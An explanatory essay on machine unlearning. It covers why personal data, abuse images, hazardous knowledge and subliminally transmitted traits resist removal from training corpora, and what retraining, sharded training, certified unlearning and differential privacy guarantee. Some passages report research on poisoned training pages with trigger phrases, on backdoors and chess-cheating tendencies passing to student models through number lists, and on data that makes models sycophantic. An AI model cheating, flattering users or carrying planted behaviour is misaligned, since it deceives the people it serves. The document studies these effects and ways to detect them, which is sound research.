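# Removing unwanted training data that cannot be cleanly separated: what unlearning, attribution and audits guarantee

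## Training corpora, unwanted content and what removal means

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of particular training data from a machine-learning model after training. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, who imagined systems that could forget chosen data completely and quickly. Most early work was a response to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Whether that right extends to what a trained model has learned from their data is still disputed. Researchers have since become interested in removing copyrighted text, dangerous knowledge and sabotaged training data as well. They now mostly study large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT,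 which developers train on an enormous collection of documents called the training corpus.

### A deletion request

Suppose a vet asks an AI developer to delete everything about her from its model. She attaches a list of what she has found online: her practice's staff page, her entry in a professional register, and two local newspaper articles that quote her. All four include her full name, so they are easy to find. The corpus probably holds more pages about her. Another site may have copied one of the articles with a few words changed. Her brother's blog describes a holiday with "my sister the vet" without naming her. Somebody on a forum has complained about her fees and misspelt her surname. She doesn't know about some of these pages.

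The developer can't complete the list for her. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, and that this limits its ability to find what relates to a person who asks. There is also a lot of data to search. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives the size of its datasets as trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) adds that the tools a developer would use for such a search are imperfect machine-learning systems. Even with a perfect tool, someone would have to decide what counts as being about her. The paper's example is a person who wants their photographs removed from an image model's training data, where it is unclear whether deletion should extend to family photos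 with other people in them or to pictures where the person is only in the background. The brother's blog raises the same difficulty in text, since it is his account of his own holiday.

Developers remove some personal data before training. OpenAI says it excludes sites that aggregate personal information, removes duplicates, and runs a tool that detects and masks personal details. These steps make the model less likely to learn about the vet, but they don't produce a list of the personal data that remains.

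In practice, she can get less than she asked for. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* tells applicants to supply the personal details in question, links to the chats in which they appear, detailed reasons and proof of identity. If OpenAI accepts the request, it will stop the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI notes that people sometimes call this "erasure", but it makes no promise in that document about the corpus or the model itself. A developer might prefer to promise so little because of what training does to her pages.

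### How documents shape a model

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Software first splits each document into tokens and replaces each token with an integer. The model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which could plausibly continue with "right", "around" or "back".

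The training program then looks up which token really does come next in the document and scores the prediction. The score is the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token:

loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

If the model gave the true token one chance in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6; at one chance in two it is about 0.7. Next the program computes the gradient, which says, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

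new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

After that it takes the next batch of text and repeats the process, over the whole corpus.

The newspaper sentence that quotes the vet affects the model's parameters only through a gradient, a set of tiny adjustments to nearly all of them. The training program averages these adjustments with those from other documents in the same batch before applying them. The next batch starts from the changed parameters, so its adjustments depend on the earlier ones. By the end of training, the sentence's contribution is spread across billions of parameters that the rest of the corpus has also shaped. Nobody can simply subtract it, because every later step would have been slightly different without it. An administrator can delete a database row without changing the other rows, but the finished model has no separate entry for the sentence that could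 be deleted in the same way.

OpenAI concludes from the same facts that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". That is a fair description of what is in the file, but it should reassure the vet less than it seems to, because a model can reproduce passages of which it holds no copy in any ordinary sense. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document. It produced the next 25 tokens exactly in 151,598 cases, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model did so in 175,813.

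Much of the text that models memorise this way is repeated many times across the web. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar search on OLMo-2-1B, an openly published model, which turned up many software licences and other boilerplate. Models are probably much less likely to reproduce a single mention of a person word for word than a copyright notice. If directory sites have copied the vet's register entry, the risk for that entry is somewhere in between.

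### Three kinds of unwanted content

Unwanted content in a corpus is called contamination. (The word also refers to test questions that leak into training data, which is a separate problem.) The vet wants no trace of her personal data, but what removal must achieve depends on her reasons. If she objects that a company used her data without asking, hiding it from users doesn't address her objection. In that case, as Bogen and colleagues point out, she may not object to a model that guesses things about her from data other people agreed to share. If she is afraid of strangers getting her home address, the model's outputs are what matter.

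Requests to remove hazardous knowledge typically come from a developer's own safety team or a government. They want the model to lack a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, and care little which document taught it. A few documents are dangerous in themselves, and Bogen and colleagues give the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example. But much of the ability comes from harmless material. High-school chemistry is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and a developer who deleted all of it would lose a lot of adjacent knowledge, meaning wanted knowledge that is close in subject to what should be removed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must forget bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or the broadly relevant chemistry too. Someone has to make that policy choice before anyone can list what to remove.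 They find a request to "forget Stephen King" similarly vague, since it could mean his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

Attackers may also plant poisoned examples in the corpus to change how the model behaves. For example, an attacker might publish pages that pair a rare phrase with a harmful response, so that the model misbehaves when a user's request contains the phrase and seems normal otherwise. The developer wants to remove the planted behaviour, but the pages may look innocent, and only the attacker has a complete list of them.

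### The list and the baseline

Researchers have formalized these requests as a single problem. The examples listed for removal form the forget set F, and the rest of the corpus D is the retain set, D ∖ F. An unlearning method should turn the model trained on D into one that is, at least approximately, indistinguishable from the retraining baseline, which is the model the developer would get by training from scratch on D ∖ F. Retraining would meet this standard, but for the largest models it often costs too much, and every new deletion request would require another run, so researchers look for shortcuts.

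The baseline, a model retrained without the listed data, can often still reproduce information that was on the list. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a toy corpus of shapes from which someone wants to remove two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still gets the two circles right because many other circles remain in the corpus, but it gets the star wrong because there were few stars. Similarly, if the vet lists her staff page while six directory sites still carry the practice's address, the retrained model may well still give out the address. The removal would then still fully meet the formal standard, and a model that refused to give the address would be further from the baseline.

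### Removal and suppression

The vet's address shows why removal and suppression need separate names. Bogen and colleagues, a group of more than thirty specialists in machine learning, law and policy, use "removal" for ending the influence of particular training data on the model's parameters and "suppression" for preventing certain outputs, whatever the parameters encode. They argue that neither can substitute for the other, and there are real cases of each without the other.

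Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that removing text from a corpus does not always stop a model from producing it. In the second half of their experiment, they deleted every exact occurrence of the passages that their model had memorised, then trained new models from scratch. This is the strongest form of removal available, since it produces the retraining baseline itself. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. When the researchers used a much stricter filter, deleting any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a memorised passage, the figure fell to about 1%. They randomly picked a few of the passages that the models could still complete and searched the original corpus for similar text. Each time they found near-copies that differed just enough to escape the matching rule. Under the stricter filter, a larger share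 of the passages that the models still completed could be worked out by continuing a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals.

The researchers removed everything on their list, so a developer who had done the same could truthfully claim complete removal by that measure, even though near-copies stayed in the corpus. A similar problem arises with images. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, and its corpus contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues report that it can still draw a recognisable Mickey because people had shared personal photographs that included him.

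The reverse case appeared in late 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error message if it was about to write "David Mayer". A handful of other names also triggered the error, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. Ars Technica attributed this to a hard-coded filter that stops the output before it reaches the user. Willison (2024) noted that several of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. The block applied only to the consumer apps, so the models could still produce the names for programmers who used OpenAI's API, the interface for outside software. A block like this is also as easy to remove as to add. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported soon afterwards that "David Mayer" worked again but other names still caused the error.

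The person affected usually can't tell whether the data has been removed or only suppressed. ChatGPT had falsely stated that a Norwegian man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his sons. By the time the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority in March 2025, ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story because it now searched the web when someone asked about a person. Euronews (2025) reported noyb's view that the false data might still be in the system and that Holmen had no way to find out. In an earlier dispute over a wrong date of birth, according to Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI had replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. If ChatGPT made up the story about Holmen, as seems likely, perhaps no page in the corpus contains it, and it is hard to see what he would put in a forget set.

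The research literature uses "unlearning" for both suppression and erasure. Most unlearning methods for language models aim at suppression, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, defends this as pragmatic because full erasure is hard to guarantee. Testing a model's outputs can't distinguish suppression from erasure. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. They located the internal features that corresponded to a supposedly forgotten category and adjusted them while the classifier was running. With most of the methods, the classifier regained much of its lost ability to recognize the category. Yoon and colleagues would therefore reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match the retraining baseline for a precisely specified forget set, and call the rest by other names.

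Triantafillou and colleagues draw a different distinction, between removing the influence of the listed examples, which they call untraining, and removing everything those examples represent. The vet originally asked for the second when she wrote "everything about me", and the four pages were only what she could find. To meet her request, a method would have to produce a model that matches one trained without any of the relevant documents. The researchers concede that in practice nobody may be able to specify all those documents, and that an incomplete list does not determine the larger set it came from. Yet a guarantee of removal always has the form "as if the model had never seen the data on this list", so it is unclear what the guarantee is worth when the list is incomplete or nobody can draw one up.

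## Four ways unwanted content resists separation

The vet's list was incomplete partly because she hadn't searched hard enough. A developer with better tools would find the copied newspaper article and the misspelt complaint on the forum, but no amount of searching would fill the other gaps. Unwanted content can be undetected so far, scattered over many documents, implied by documents that are each wanted, or invisible, meaning that the data carries it in patterns unrelated to the text's meaning.

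### Undetected

For research, the non-profit LAION compiled LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. LAION filtered the collection for illegal material before releasing it, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the AI researcher Alex Champandard later came across a link whose Spanish caption appeared to describe child exploitation, and tipped off David Thiel at Stanford.

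Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset mainly by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that software computes from files. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches resized copies. This method lets researchers search without looking at the pictures, and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* confirms that they did not look at them. Thiel also looked for pictures similar to the known ones and ran machine-learning classifiers, which turned up new candidates that outside parties then verified. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported 3,226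 suspected instances, 1,008 of them externally validated.

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version eight months later. LAION (2024) obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and 3,114 more from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of its own images, which it had computed in early 2023 to guard against tampering. It found 1,129 matches with the Canadian list, 18 with the Internet Watch Foundation's and 1,714 with Thiel's. Some links matched more than one list, so LAION removed a total of 2,236 links, or 0.000038% of the dataset.

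LAION calls this figure a strict upper bound, because many of the links are probably dead. But it covers only material that LAION's partners knew about by July 2024, and Thiel's new candidates show that a list of known images can miss some. To catch unlisted material, LAION removed the links to all pictures that an automatic classifier had scored as almost certainly unsafe and whose text also triggered a keyword filter. This removed 65 million links, about 29,000 for each one that matched a hash.

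Other searches have had the same limitation. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 known or suspected images of abuse or other harm to minors in NudeNet, a set of 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build nudity detectors. NudeNet had been publicly available since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The centre did not look for abuse images that it didn't already know. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon found hundreds of thousands of items of such content in 2025 and removed them before training. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, all of Amazon's reports came from hash matches to known material.

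Abuse images are the easiest kind of contamination to separate. Each image is unwanted regardless of what else is in the corpus, so the developer only needs the right label for each item. A good enough classifier could supply the labels without a list, and OpenAI (2026) described a classifier for abuse images in November. Real classifiers miss some abuse images and flag some harmless ones, which is a serious problem at this scale, but better classifiers would reduce it.

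### Scattered

Deleting one page does little if the same words are on forty others. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, measured duplication in standard corpora. In C4, a large collection of web pages, they found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. About 3% of the documents in C4 were near-duplicates of another document, compared with 13.6% in RealNews, a collection of news articles. Repeated passages of at least 50 tokens made up 7% of the text in C4 and 19% in RealNews. News sites often reprint each other's stories, so the two newspaper articles among the four pages on the vet's list may have copies elsewhere. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, later classed about half the documents in two other corpora, including the English part of LAION-5B, as duplicates.

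Developers routinely remove exact duplicates, but altered copies are harder to find. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that a copy with some of its words changed can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. This fits the way training works, because similar passages produce similar gradients, which push the parameters in similar directions, so their effects add up. It also helps to explain why the models that Liu and colleagues retrained could still complete so many of the deleted passages.

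Shilov and colleagues found that shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. This is reassuring for a novelist who doesn't want a model to recite her chapters, since paraphrases of them do less harm. It helps the vet less, because a model can learn her address from any sentence that states it.

To remove scattered content, a developer would have to identify every passage in the corpus that carries it. A strict matching rule misses paraphrases, while a loose one deletes wanted text, such as a notice for a charity dog show held at the vet's practice. The content may also be split across pages, with her name on one and her street on another, so that no single page contains what she wants removed.

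### Implied

A model can sometimes put such fragments together. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Connecting the Dots* whether a model could recover censored knowledge from hints scattered through its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, training the finished models further on a small set of examples. In one experiment, every example gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed one identified only by a code number. The models could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. In another experiment, models that had seen only the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased.

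None of those training examples is objectionable, and a search of the file for "Paris" in connection with the code number would find nothing. But the inference was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated facts. The researchers had also filled the training file with hints about the hidden fact, whereas a real corpus would contain only a few among trillions of tokens. So the experiment shows that models can make this kind of inference, but not how often they do so in ordinary training. I expect it to be more common in today's models, which are far more capable than GPT-4.

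Language models can infer personal details from small clues. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments by Reddit users and asked them to guess the writers' location, income, sex and other attributes. The best model's first guess was right in up to 85% of cases. In one example, the writer complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. The comments were in the prompt, not in the training corpus, so the models had an easier task than in the Paris experiment. But the result suggests that even if the vet removed every page that gives her address, a model could still work it out from what remains.

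The same problem affects hazardous knowledge. For example, someone can derive toxic molecules from school chemistry. To list implied content, a developer would have to know which combinations of documents lead to the unwanted conclusion. A corpus of a billion documents contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and some conclusions will need more than two documents. Even if the developer found a dangerous combination, every document in it would be wanted, so removing the conclusion would mean deleting something useful. Even then, another document would often supply the same hint.

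### Invisible

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pick up a trait from training data in which a reader could not detect it, unlike the Paris experiment, where a patient reader with a map could have worked out the answer. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without giving it the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. In another version, the teacher was a model that behaved badly in many situations. Students trained on its numbers also misbehaved, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

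Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that further training has changed the teacher's by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

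student's change = step size × JᵀJd

The overlap between this and the teacher's own change is

d · (student's change) = step size × |Jd|²

which is never negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the step never takes the student away from the teacher, and usually takes it closer. If a love of owls is part of d, then training on numbers can bring some of it along. The argument needs a shared starting point, since a change to one model's parameters has no obvious meaning in another's.

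The theorem covers one small training step and a teacher with altered parameters, but in most experiments the teacher has only received an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that in those cases the student learns a constant shift in its internal activity that has the effect the missing instruction would have had.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw that matched only how often the biased teacher used each number. Between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in small Pythia models, and 5% to 36% survived in OLMo; both are openly published model families. At least in Pythia, then, much of the signal is a slight tilt in the statistics of the whole dataset. A developer can't find that part by looking for a few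 incriminating lists, because any one list could easily have come from a teacher with no interest in animals.

#### Paraphrases, skills and cheating

Ordinary prose, like number lists, can pass a teacher model's preference to a student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a GPT-4.1 nano teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. They kept only paraphrases that another model judged faithful and that contained no words linked to dolphins. A student trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The gain was 18.1 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect varied by animal. Eagles gained 11.1 points, elephants and wolves gained less than 3, and owls showed no significant change.

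Traits more serious than a taste for dolphins can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. They also gave a teacher a strong tendency to cheat at computer chess and trained students on number lists that it wrote. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A backdoor also partly passed through number lists. The results depended heavily on the training method, and the students never matched their teachers.

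#### How far the effect reaches

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. They found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters, and that it depended on whether the student had the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the training prompt and 12.9% without it.

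Their point about prompts stands, but the title claims too much. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison with a suitable learning rate for each rank. With about 26,000 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student only 3%. But full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference when they supplied far more data. Tang and colleagues also achieved transmission with full fine-tuning in a small model. It is worrying that more data strengthens the effect here, because it usually dilutes a quirk.

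A more important limit is that the effect is weak between different base models, meaning models that did not start from the same trained parameters. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues did find some, by counting how many students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a control group:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
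|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

So transfer between base models does happen, but it is usually tiny when the training data consists of numbers. A few students gained much more, though in Pythia the largest gains often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. Prose seems to transfer preferences between model families more easily. However, Feng and colleagues report that in one well-known case, people and AI judges could often spot faint traces of the preference by reading the data, which would make that case partly a detection problem.

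The risk is therefore greatest for developers who train a new model on text from an earlier version of it, which is common practice. Text from other companies' models, which is now widespread on the web, is probably a smaller risk.

#### Detecting a hidden trait

If a teacher's instruction has shaped a dataset, the original model should predict the data better when given the same instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses this to recover the instruction from the data. Its method, SALVE, first finds a string of artificial tokens that makes the data as predictable as possible. It then prompts the model to put that string into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. With number lists from teachers that favoured a particular animal, SALVE produced an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It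 worked even on datasets that had failed to change a student's behaviour.

Hu and colleagues also tested SALVE on a dataset that no biased teacher had written. They started with 740,000 existing pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better, and selected 25,000 that favoured the answers a flattering model would prefer. Training on this selection made even unrelated models more sycophantic, and SALVE usually recovered instructions that described the trait. But these instructions can include invented details, and one included an irrelevant warning about carbohydrates. So far they have tested SALVE only on datasets built to contain a hidden trait.

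Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the parameters. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks from one teacher. It fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on each and records the changes. The skills that the copies learn differ from task to task, but the trait should be much the same in all of them. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary in each direction, the estimate of the trait is

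estimated direction ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

which favours directions that all the copies share. Exaggerating the change in that direction made a model bring up its favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, and subtracting the right amount removed the preference without harming the model's work. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences in one model. They also warn that the formula always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait to find.

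Someone who suspects a particular trait could test the student for it, but might pick the wrong one. Zhao and Zhong (*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, 2026) found that in 75.3% of their evaluations, another trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could increase its student's preference for green.

A developer can use these methods to flag a dataset, but not to identify which documents to delete. If the signal is a statistical skew, there may be no good way to choose them. The developer would need to know which model wrote each text and what that model was like. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping such records and testing the source model directly. A company can do this for text it generates itself, but web pages seldom include the name of the model that wrote them.

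#### What a perfect classifier could do

Suppose a developer had a perfect classifier, one that reads each document on its own and never misjudges whether its content is wanted.

| Kind | What the developer would need to know | Would a perfect classifier solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected | The right label for each document | Yes |
| Scattered | Which passages carry the same content | Partly: it would catch copies and paraphrases, but not fragments that are harmless on their own |
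| Implied | Which combinations of documents lead to the conclusion | No: each document really is wanted |
| Invisible | Which model wrote the text, and what traits it had | No: nothing in the meaning of the text is unwanted |

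## What retraining without the listed data guarantees

If the developer accepts the vet's list of four pages as it stands, deletes those pages from the corpus and trains a new model from scratch, the pages never produce a gradient for the new model, so they can't influence it. The developer can say this without running any tests.

Comparing the new parameters with the old ones would show very little about whether the data was removed, because training software picks the starting parameters and the order of the documents at random, so even two runs on the same corpus give different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires that every model the procedure might produce be exactly as likely after unlearning as after training without the deleted data. Under this definition, the evidence for removal is the procedure rather than the finished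 file, and the developer is assumed to be honest about having followed it.

The obstacle to retraining is the amount of computation it takes. Liu and colleagues needed about eight days on one H100 chip to train their 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens, and computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from Google, reports a 13-trillion-token corpus for the company's older Gemma 2 27B model. By the same arithmetic, one training run for that model would take a single chip about 140 years, or two thousand chips about four weeks. Today's largest models take far more computation. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters, which is fair if the developer must retrain for every request. But developers train new models anyway,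 and leaving four pages out of the next one adds almost no work. The vet would have to wait for that model, and people would go on using the old one in the meantime.

### Retraining only the part that saw the page

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which gives the same guarantee with less computation. The developer has to adopt it before the first training run. Software divides the corpus at random into shards, say 20, and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of gradients between models. All 20 models make a prediction for each question, and the software takes a vote or an average. If one of the vet's pages is in shard 7, only model 7 was trained on it, so the developer retrains model 7 without the page and keeps the other 19.

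Slicing saves more time. The software trains each model in stages, first on slice 1 of its shard, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, and saves the parameters before adding each new slice. If the page is in slice 30, training can restart from the parameters saved just before that slice was added.

With S shards and R slices, the best possible speed-up for one deletion is (R + 1)S/2, which is 510 for 20 shards and 50 slices. With those settings, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight deletions from a dataset of purchases, 2.45 times for 18 deletions from a set of house-number images, and 1.36 times for 39 deletions from ImageNet, a large image collection. The measured speed-ups are smaller partly because the best case requires the deleted item to be in the last slice. A bigger reason is that deletions are spread across different shards. Eight random deletions affect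 six or seven of the 20 shards on average, and 39 affect about 17. Deleting one person's 40 pages, if they were scattered through the corpus, would therefore require the developer to retrain most of the models.

Accuracy also drops, since each model learns from a twentieth of the data. The drop was under two percentage points on the two simpler tasks but 19.45 points on ImageNet. Starting from a model pretrained on other data reduced the ImageNet drop to about two points, though the guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data. *SoK* describes a dilemma, because using more shards means each deletion takes less computation but leaves the developer with more models to train and maintain. A chatbot built this way could also have to run 20 models to produce every token.

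According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee is exact only if people choose what to delete without reference to the model. But the vet may well write to the developer because the model has output her address. Her request then depends on the model, and therefore on how the software happened to divide the corpus. To cover such requests, the paper modifies the method so that the software selects each shard independently of the others.

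### Certificates of closeness

Certified unlearning gives up the exact match. The developer edits the trained model and proves that the result is statistically close to the retraining baseline. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that for every set T of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

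and that the same holds with "unlearned" and "retrained" swapped.

T can stand for any property someone might test. For example, it could be the set of models that give out the vet's address when asked. Suppose retraining would produce such a model with probability 1%. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, unlearning produces one with probability at most about 1.1%. Because the inequality holds for every T, no test of the model can distinguish unlearning from retraining much better than guessing. The δ allows for a small chance of failure. Retraining has ε = 0 and δ = 0.

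Edited parameters can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that the removed data was used in training. Guo and colleagues give an example in which each training example has its own parameter, which stays at exactly zero if the example is absent. If a method shrinks this parameter to 0.001, anyone who sees that value can tell that the example was there. Certified methods therefore usually add random noise to hide whatever the edit leaves behind.

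For linear models, such as logistic regression, their edit is

new parameters = old parameters + H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the deleted example's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. The formula estimates how far the best parameters move once the example no longer pulls on them. In least-squares regression the loss is exactly quadratic, so the estimate is exact and the method needs no noise. In logistic regression a small error remains, and noise from the original training run masks it.

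These errors add up over successive deletions. The software keeps a running total and retrains from scratch when the total passes a limit. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) showed that an attacker can contribute examples designed to trigger this retraining when he later asks for their deletion. The certificate still covers the result, but it doesn't guarantee that deletion will take less computation than retraining, which was the reason for using the method.

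Neural networks are harder because their loss doesn't have the simple bowl shape that the proof relies on. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one workaround, which adds a damping term to H to keep the step stable. But Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) object in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that the proof then requires the developer to know the curvature of the loss at a unique best model, which practical networks don't have.

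Their own method makes no assumptions about the loss. To see what it has to overcome, consider the simplest certificate for an arbitrary network. The developer scales the whole vector of parameters down to some length C, if it is longer than that, then adds noise to each parameter with standard deviation

C × √(8 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each parameter is nearly ten times the length of the entire vector, so it destroys everything the model has learned. Koloskova and colleagues instead spread the noise over many steps of further training on the retain set, which can repair the damage. They report better results than earlier methods, but a stricter certificate still requires more noise.

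Much of the newest work still concerns simpler models. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses regression with a linear model as its working example. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the example being deleted. For noisy training, it gives a full certificate only for ridge regression, a form of least squares, and it identifies non-linear training as the main obstacle for deep models.

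### Fifty pages, forty on the list

Suppose the vet searches harder and lists 40 pages, while the corpus contains 50 about her. The developer removes the 40 with a perfect certificate. This certificate compares the result with a model trained on the rest of the corpus, including the other 10 pages. If her address is on those 10, both models may have learned it. The certificate would be just as valid if the 40 listed pages were trivial and the other 10 were the only ones she cared about. Similarly, a model retrained on a corpus with undetected poisoned examples can learn the planted behaviour again.

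Differential privacy, a property of the original training run, gives some protection to pages that nobody has listed. For any two corpora that differ in one document, the probability of any training outcome may differ by at most a factor e^ε, plus δ. To ensure this, the training program limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise before updating the parameters. Guo and colleagues point out that a developer could then meet a deletion request by doing nothing, because the model is already close to what it would have been without the document. Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept this as unlearning, since the document keeps some influence, and setting ε to 0 to remove it would prevent the model from learning anything.

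The protection weakens quickly when several documents carry the same information. Take ε = 1 per document, ignore δ, and let p₁₀ be the probability that the model reveals the vet's address with all 10 unlisted pages in the corpus, p₉ the probability with nine of them, and so on. Each page can multiply the probability by at most e, so

p₁₀ ≤ e × p₉ ≤ e² × p₈ ≤ … ≤ e¹⁰ × p₀ ≈ 22,000 × p₀

If a model that had seen none of the pages would produce her address once in 100,000 tries, the bound allows the real model to produce it in up to 22% of tries. The true rate may be far lower, but a developer couldn't honestly tell her that this bound protects her. To limit the factor to e for all 10 pages together, the developer would need ε = 0.1 per page, which requires much more noise.

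Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, this way, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* reports a test on about a million passages from the training corpus, in which the researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model showed some. But VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 39.8 for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Overall, it performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier.

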